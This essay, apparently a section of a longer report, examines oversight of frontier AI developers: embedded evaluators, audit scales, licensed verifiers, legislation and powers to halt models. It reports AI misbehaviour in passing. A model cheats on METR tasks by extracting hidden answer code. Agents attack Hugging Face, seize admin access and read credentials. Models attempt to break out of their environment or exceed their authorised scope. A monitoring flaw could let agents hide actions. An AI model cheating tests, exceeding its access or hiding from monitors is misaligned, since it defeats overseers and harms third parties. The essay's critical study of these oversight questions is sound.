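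METR also depended on OpenAI for evidence. It tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model would succeed 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others, and so fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. If those scores were wrong, even an honest evaluator could have reached the wrong conclusion.

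The report also explains why METR wants to work inside companies. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. If a future model appears to misbehave less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to hide its misbehavior from the monitors. METR says that telling which is true requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.

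Re-checking is also patchy. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity "jailbreak" for hacking (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that final version, despite the institute's public funding and technical strength.

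### What developers promised in September

Developers promised more access after the summer's incidents. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing the company to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Six days later came an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

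- **Independence.** The evaluator keeps full editorial control. No developer owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on what it finds.
- **Several evaluators.** Developers admit more than one organisation, with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer can redact only a short list of sensitive material, and only for a limited time.
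- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have protection against vengeful lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators get what the developer's own senior risk staff get, including private conversations with employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several other signatories run evaluation organisations, which would gain work and access if developers complied.

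Even so, the condition on payment is weaker than the Gujarat reform. A polluting plant under the old system could have met the condition and still put pressure on its auditor. It had no need to make the fee depend on a clean report, because it could hire somebody else the following year. The call for secure funding makes up some of the difference, but the letter still lets the developer choose the evaluator.

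On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A promise to have an external auditor gives little assurance by itself, since Enron had one. Who picks the auditor and what happens when its findings are bad matter more.

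### Accenture's two jobs

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on the day the Forum published its letter. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will lead the work. Faculty will try to make models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended). Its staff are to have access comparable to an employee's, which will let them observe models during training, follow decisions about release and speak directly to employees.

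Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, twenty times the budget of the federal testing centre.

Accenture also has a business interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude, Anthropic's model, largely to help clients adopt it. An Accenture evaluator who finds a serious fault in Claude therefore hurts the reputation of a product that her colleagues recommend. This arrangement seems to conflict with the Forum's rule against other significant business.

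A large auditor can give in to a client that provides little of its revenue. Enron's fees came to well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen gave in to Enron's complaint about a partner. The fees mattered a great deal to the people who handled Enron's account. The same could happen inside Accenture, even though it has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year and can afford to lose one client.

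Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds.

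The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill, but any mistake in Accenture's methods could then affect several developers, much as four developers shared Irregular's faulty test environments.

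### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether models have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice.
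- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for results). OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
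- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work is not an independent check, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

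The table compares the other agreements with the Forum's conditions. Its main sources are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the developers' own announcements.

| | Forum's minimum | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
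| Access | Equal to highly privileged employees | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Comparable to an employee's |
| Contact with staff | Direct and one-to-one | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others on request | Within access agreed with OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Direct |
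| Right to publish | Findings and evidence | Two reports, with limits on what staff said | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | No standard yet |
| Redaction | Short list of sensitive material, for a limited time | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No standard yet |
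| Payment | Never dependent on findings | — | None, under METR's policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Anthropic pays |

Anthropic promises the broadest access, but its evaluator has the most obvious commercial conflict of interest. OpenAI's evaluators have fewer ties to the company but work under tighter restrictions.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

At least one of the four auditors, Transluce, is not independent of the company it audits. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

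Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

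The terms also fall short of what METR requested. In October it published a proposal that evaluators should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article is quoting OpenAI's own footnote here.

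OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

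Some restrictions are reasonable, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of theft, and Slack presumably contains customers' secrets and personnel disputes. The rule on conversations is harder to defend. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who thinks her manager is ignoring a danger would probably give up at that point. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments protect against blind spots, but a company that chooses which staff assessors meet may leave out the people who know about those blind spots.

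Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. How much a refusal tells the public depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose that one staff disclosure in ten reveals a serious problem, and that OpenAI would refuse to confirm 90% of those:

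- If it also refuses to confirm 30% of harmless disclosures, a refusal means a 25% chance of a serious problem (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27)).
- If it refuses only 5% of harmless ones, the chance is 67% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)).

These figures are invented, but they show why narrow grounds for secrecy matter. A company that routinely withholds information can also hide serious problems, because outsiders learn little from each refusal.

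Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to examine. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is an improvement, because directors usually learn about tests from management, but the public still won't be able to tell whether the committee acted on the findings. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, but only after raising them with its contact at OpenAI, which is slower than the unfiltered access to the board that the Forum wants.

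An unpaid evaluator can still risk losing future access if it criticizes a developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, and a harsh first report could put that assessment at risk. Tirole models a firm that tries to buy its supervisor's silence. In those terms, access is a benefit that evaluators value highly and that the developer gives up little by granting. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which help limit the influence of job offers but don't address an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

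Mowshowitz concludes that people should welcome the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but also say clearly that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Those disclosures will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than either side's announcements.

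### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders can't easily compare the "independent assessments" that different AI companies claim to have had. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for comparing them. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits but doesn't plan to conduct them.

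They define an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models and other secrets, and wider social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

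The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level examines one system for a limited time, much as the better outside evaluations do now. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the developer's word. At the highest level, verification is continuous and would withstand a developer's attempts to deceive the auditor, so governments could rely on it in a treaty. AVERI treats the first level as a starting point for developers of the most capable models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The upper levels depend on methods that nobody has yet developed.

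By these descriptions, OpenAI's pilots rank near the bottom of the scale. Transluce will work for six weeks with models, tests and transcripts that OpenAI selects. An auditor at the top level would have to account for the possibility that OpenAI had selected these materials to mislead.

The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor examined the model, so a dangerous model could earn a high level, with the auditor reporting that it is dangerous. Customers in a hurry may treat a high level as a good grade, as investors did with AAA ratings. AVERI hopes that insurers, investors and corporate buyers will create demand for audits, but they would need to read the findings as well as the level.

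### Licensed verifiers

Governments could also license private companies to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023):

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
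3. Every developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

Private regulators could pay technical staff more than a public agency can, and could change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Competition would give them a reason to find cheaper and better tests. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for a version of the scheme, calls such bodies "independent verification organizations".

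One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose each verifier wrongly approves 10% of dangerous systems and their errors are independent. A developer that can keep applying until one approves would get a dangerous system through 27% of the time with three verifiers (1 − 0.9³), rising to 41% with five. The remedy is to make the first refusal binding or have the government assign the verifier, though assignment gives up much of the competition the scheme is meant to create.

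Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise verifiers and revoke the licence of any that approves bad systems, which would discourage them from competing on leniency. This could work for frequent, visible harms such as bad medical advice, but rare disasters happen too seldom to show which verifiers are lenient. If a lenient verifier's clients together had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a strict verifier's clients had a 0.1% chance, the lenient one would still have a 90% chance of no catastrophe in its first decade, against 99% for the strict one. The government would have to re-test a sample of approved models itself, which takes the expertise it was hoping to get from the verifiers.

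Withdrawing a licence also gets harder as verifiers get fewer and larger, as the case of the big accounting firms shows.

California's SB 813 would have put a voluntary version of the scheme into law. Under the version State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would submit a plan for assessing risks and staying independent of the industry. The attorney general could revoke its designation if it lost that independence or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage.

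That defence was the most contentious part. It gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, but it also makes a wrongful certificate much more harmful. A court that would otherwise look afresh at an injured person's evidence has a reason to rely on the verifier instead, so one mistake can defeat both the verifier's assessment and the court's review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and a broad legal shield seems the quickest way to produce that result. A certificate that counted as evidence of care, without deciding the case, would do less damage if the verifier was wrong.

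### Paying through a pool

With a pooled fund, developers would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. Every large developer would pay a levy, and a separate body would use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. An evaluator could then displease a developer without losing income. The Gujarat reform worked this way, and Anthropic says a pooled fund is one of the two long-term options it favours.

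Contributions would have to be compulsory. If one company supplied 40% of a voluntary pool, its threat to leave would put pressure on the fund's managers, much as the threat of losing a client puts pressure on an auditor. Basing the levy on revenue or computing power would keep the burden on small developers low.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Many firms can measure waste water, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced models, and they have different specialities. Biologists, for example, would be poorly suited to testing a model's hacking skills. The fund would have to keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk and draw from those lists, some of which might contain only two names.

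Whoever runs the pool would be the obvious target for capture. Developers would want seats on its board, and evaluators who depend on it for work would have little reason to criticise it. Having one body set the levy and another assign the work would make capture harder but slow the process down.

Paying auditors from a pool wouldn't give them access either. The UK institute doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but it still couldn't test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A fund would need the legal power to demand access, or an agreement in which developers grant it in advance.

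### What the law asks for

California has come close to requiring audits of AI developers more than once. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in 2025.

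SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against those risks. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Another California bill, AB 1405, dealt with the auditors. Its 2025 version would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet standards for their reports, and would let members of the public report misconduct. These rules address liability, which the embedded arrangements mostly leave out. At present, a careless AI evaluator risks its reputation and future invitations from developers. But the bill didn't require developers to hire auditors, so on its own it would regulate only the audits that companies chose to buy.

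The European code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside testing. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. They can skip the assessment if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while so few evaluators exist, but it also gives a reluctant developer an interest in keeping them scarce. Signatories choose their own evaluators, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

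### Promises on paper

Laws that rely on developers' own safety frameworks are only as strong as those frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

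Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does, but no company earned any of the remaining 48%.

The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and a company's framework is a poor guide to its behaviour. A company could write that it welcomes external auditors and then show them nothing, or invite them in without mentioning them in its framework. The 2025 scores also predate the September pledges.

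California can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own published frameworks. The threat of a fine makes a company's commitments more credible, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep any commitment on outside audits vague.

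## Who can stop an AI system, and do they use the power?

An honest audit changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. To stop a model during training, testing or use, an overseer needs four things:

- legal authority, meaning a law, contract or company charter that lets it order a stop;
- timely information, so that it learns of the danger while a stop would still help;
- technical means, such as control over the computers that run the model;
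- willingness to bear the cost, which may include lost revenue, a lost lead over rivals, and blame if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

An overseer needs all four of these to stop a system. If it had each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it could stop a dangerous system only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In practice the four tend to conflict, because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that would lose money if it were stopped.

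It is not always technically possible to stop an AI system. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that the public has downloaded. Agents can also interfere with the controls. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI (2026) reported that it still managed to deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved.

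### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the authority to do this because it ran the nonprofit that controlled the company. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

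The directors had too little information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, as DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) recounts. Another, Ilya Sutskever, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo against Altman, drawing much of its material from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, so the board had badly misjudged the effects of the dismissal.

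Altman's removal is an imperfect test of override authority, because the board wasn't trying to halt a model. Employees would probably have resisted a delay of a few weeks to one release less than they resisted losing their chief executive and perhaps their share sale. Their revolt may also have corrected a mistake. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the removal was a mistake, the directors' legal authority was not enough to make it last when employees could quit.

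### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four founding members. He left the committee later that year.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead on conditions:

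- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require the corporation to reduce risks, up to halting the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board, as Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out.

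The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had ever done so. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He said nobody had pushed back.

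This is the best evidence that an independent body inside a developer uses its power to stop releases. But Kolter didn't say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. If management agreed to every request, nobody knows what would happen after a refusal.

The committee also depends on management for information. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, so outsiders can't tell whether that right covers a dangerous training run as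 well as a release.

### Anthropic's trust and its dropped pledge

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, gives outside trustees who hold no shares in the company the power to elect some of its directors. The number they elect was to grow until they chose a majority of the board.

The trustees have power over directors but no direct power over models. A trustee who thinks a release is dangerous has to persuade the directors or wait to replace them, which is too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking other companies. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This guards against trustees who use their power very badly, but it leaves the final decision with people who have money at stake.

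Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it dropped the promise in a rewritten safety policy, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

That argument has some merit, because one company's pause doesn't stop its rivals from building the same thing. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The company also judges for itself whether it has a lead. The earlier policy let the board make changes after consulting the Trust, so the trustees could object but had no veto.

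OpenAI's promises have a similar gap. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous ability. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower framework to comply with California and EU rules, and it omits that commitment. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, so the promise to stop has weaker legal backing than the commitments in that framework.

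### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused its own work several times in 2026, but not when a pause could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents moving through the network using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, days before the attack.

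The on-call staff received the alert two weeks early and could presumably have stopped the tests, but they misjudged what it meant. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the safety committee about the alert.

It is also unclear how OpenAI discovered the attack. The company wrote in July that its security team had found the activity internally. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, says OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

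The pauses came afterwards. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and on The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| What OpenAI paused | For how long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use internet tools | From late July, with different restart dates | Checked each type of work and added controls where needed |
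| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened its research systems and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Set new safety and security requirements |
| Training of its most capable models | From late September to 1 October | Barred internet access and had AI agents try to break out |

On 28 September OpenAI also said it would hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays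 new AI model over security concerns*.

Management seems to have made these decisions. OpenAI did not credit any board committee with the pauses in its August and September announcements. In July the company said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls, and that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. The commentator Alex Goryachev similarly says that under the Preparedness Framework the company's leaders decide and the committee oversees them. The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, or management may have acted early because it expected the committee to object.

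Leaving such decisions to management has advantages, because managers have the best information and direct control of the computers. The pauses were also serious, since OpenAI says the tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But managers can also end a pause when they like, on evidence they choose. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided that the results were good enough.

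Outsiders learned of the October restart three weeks after it happened, when OpenAI announced it on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

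Stopping was also unusually easy because OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment and the heads of rival companies were calling for a slower pace. A harder test would be a stop that management opposed while a competitor was about to overtake the company, and there is no public example of such a stop at any leading developer.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

A public authority can act without management's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, examine a model, and require a developer to reduce risks or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide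 annual turnover.

The European Commission would normally work up to this gradually. It says its AI Office's "first tool of choice" is informal "technical compliance dialogues", with formal powers kept for cases where these are not enough. A more structured dialogue can follow. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, if the developer then offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, as in EU competition cases.

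No public report so far shows the Commission restricting or withdrawing a model. The threat of such action may still have changed what developers agreed to in private, but outsiders cannot check. Starting with dialogue makes sense where the developer understands the model far better than the regulator does, but it is too slow for emergencies like the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

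A power to take a model off the market also does little about a model still in testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. The Commission would first have to know about the testing, and then use its power to require safeguards instead.

The fine may not deter a determined developer. Suppose that a company earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in Europe. The largest fine would be $1.2 billion, while withdrawing its main model could cost it most of its $10 billion in annual European revenue. The company might prefer to pay the fine and argue in court, unless the Commission could fine it again for continuing to offer the model.

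### Weaker powers in Washington

No U.S. federal agency has a general power to halt a leading AI model, and the California and New York laws leave decisions about release to the developer. A president might try to use emergency statutes written for other purposes, and courts would then have to decide how far those statutes extend.

Courts are the main way to force an AI system to stop. A judge can issue a temporary order within days if somebody brings evidence of imminent harm. Lack of information would probably be the obstacle, as California says it has been in its case against OpenAI.

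The table compares the holders of the power. None has all four of the things that a stop requires.

| Holder | Legal authority | Timely information | Technical means | Willingness to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's management | Full | Best available, but misread in June | Direct | Shown, in favourable conditions |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt releases; the exact terms are secret | Depends on management | Through management | Two formal delays, neither resisted |
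| Anthropic's Trust | Elects directors | Depends on management | Through the board | Unknown |
| European Commission | Strong for models on the EU market | Can demand documents and access | Through the developer | Untested |
| US federal agencies | No general power to halt | Patchy | Through the developer or a court | Untested |

### Several off switches

Other parties could also help decide whether a system keeps running. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an AI system should need a digital certificate before it works in a hospital, a port or a power grid. The system would be scored from 0 to 100 on each of five measures: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control, and how well outsiders can audit it. In dangerous settings, it would have to reach the threshold on every measure, so good behaviour in tests could not make up for a faulty off switch.

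The certificate would expire after a set time. Regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators could each end it sooner, for instance after a serious incident. Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcing by refusing to cover systems without a certificate.

Insurers are an attractive choice to hold the power to revoke because they pay for accidents, which gives them a reason to act even when a government is reluctant. But they gain little from a useful system, so they may revoke too readily. Wrongful blocks also become more common when any one of several parties can say no, as in committees that need unanimous approval. Saparning says little about how an operator could contest a mistaken revocation.

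Nobody has tested the scheme, and it has two deeper problems. Saparning wants cryptographic fingerprints on all the evidence, which would expose anyone who altered a test result later but not a developer who submitted a false one. He also wants every major system to pass through one scoring layer, and expects whoever runs it to earn large profits. That layer would recreate the single point of failure that several off switches are supposed to remove. The certificate would cover only systems in use, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's tests in July.

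### A power worth capturing

Developers and their rivals would both gain from capturing an override. A government that controlled one might not need to use it. It could hint that a model would face a safety review unless the company changed how the model answers political questions, and no order would appear on the record.

The main argument against creating a strong power to stop AI systems is that whoever holds it could sell or abuse it. Rost, citing the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, adds that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand.

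Weak powers have a cost too, since a body that can only publish reports cannot stop an attack in progress. Constitutional lawyers have long faced a similar choice over emergency government, and many of them start with the Roman dictatorship. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic could put one man in charge during a crisis:

1. The Senate judged that an emergency existed and called for a dictator.
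2. One of the two consuls, the Republic's highest elected officials, named the dictator. By custom he did not name himself.
3. The dictator took command to deal with a stated task, and the other officials had to obey him.
4. He stepped down when he had finished the task, and after six months at the latest.

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino (2004) stress in *The Law of the Exception* that the dictator, who gained power from the emergency, was not among those who declared it. He could suspend ordinary legal protections, but his job was to restore the existing order, not to write a new one.

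The limits on Roman dictators did not survive the Republic's civil wars. Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC without a fixed term and used it to rewrite the laws, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies that the Senate couldn't resist. Formal limits on an AI override would likewise depend on somebody strong enough to enforce them, such as a court that the president obeys.

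Ferejohn and Pasquino contrast the Roman model with that of established democracies today, which tend to pass ordinary statutes giving the executive special powers. The legislature can supervise those powers and take them back. But a statute passed in a crisis easily becomes permanent, and legislators may be reluctant to oppose the executive while people are frightened. A power to halt AI models would most likely come from a statute, so it would share these weaknesses.

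The comparison with Rome is imperfect in two ways. The holder of an AI override could do less damage than a dictator, because the override can only forbid actions, while a dictator could command armies. But an AI threat can be harder to recognise than an invading army was for a Roman senator. OpenAI's own staff looked at an attack in preparation and judged that it could continue.

### Putting limits on a stop

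Overseers should be able to order short stops on weak evidence, but long ones only on strong evidence. If a stop costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, it is worth ordering when the probability of that harm is above C/H. For a possible harm of $50 billion, a one-month pause that costs $100 million is worth ordering if the probability is above 0.2%, but a permanent withdrawal that costs $5 billion needs a probability above 10%.

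An expiry date keeps a stop short and makes the power to order one less attractive to capture, because a developer would pay much less to prevent a brief stop than a permanent one. But a developer can wait out a short stop while investigators are still reading the records, so the overseer needs some way to extend it.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60% of the members. An AI regulator might similarly need a second body's agreement to stop a system for more than a few days, and a court's agreement to stop it for more than a few months.

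Requiring two bodies to agree also works better for extending a stop than for ordering one. If both must agree to the initial order, a developer can keep a dangerous system running by capturing just one of them. If either can order a three-day stop but both must agree to extend it, a captured body can't block the initial stop or prolong an unjustified one by itself. It could still refuse a justified extension, so a court would need the power to break the deadlock. The law would also have to forbid a body from ordering repeated three-day stops on the same evidence.

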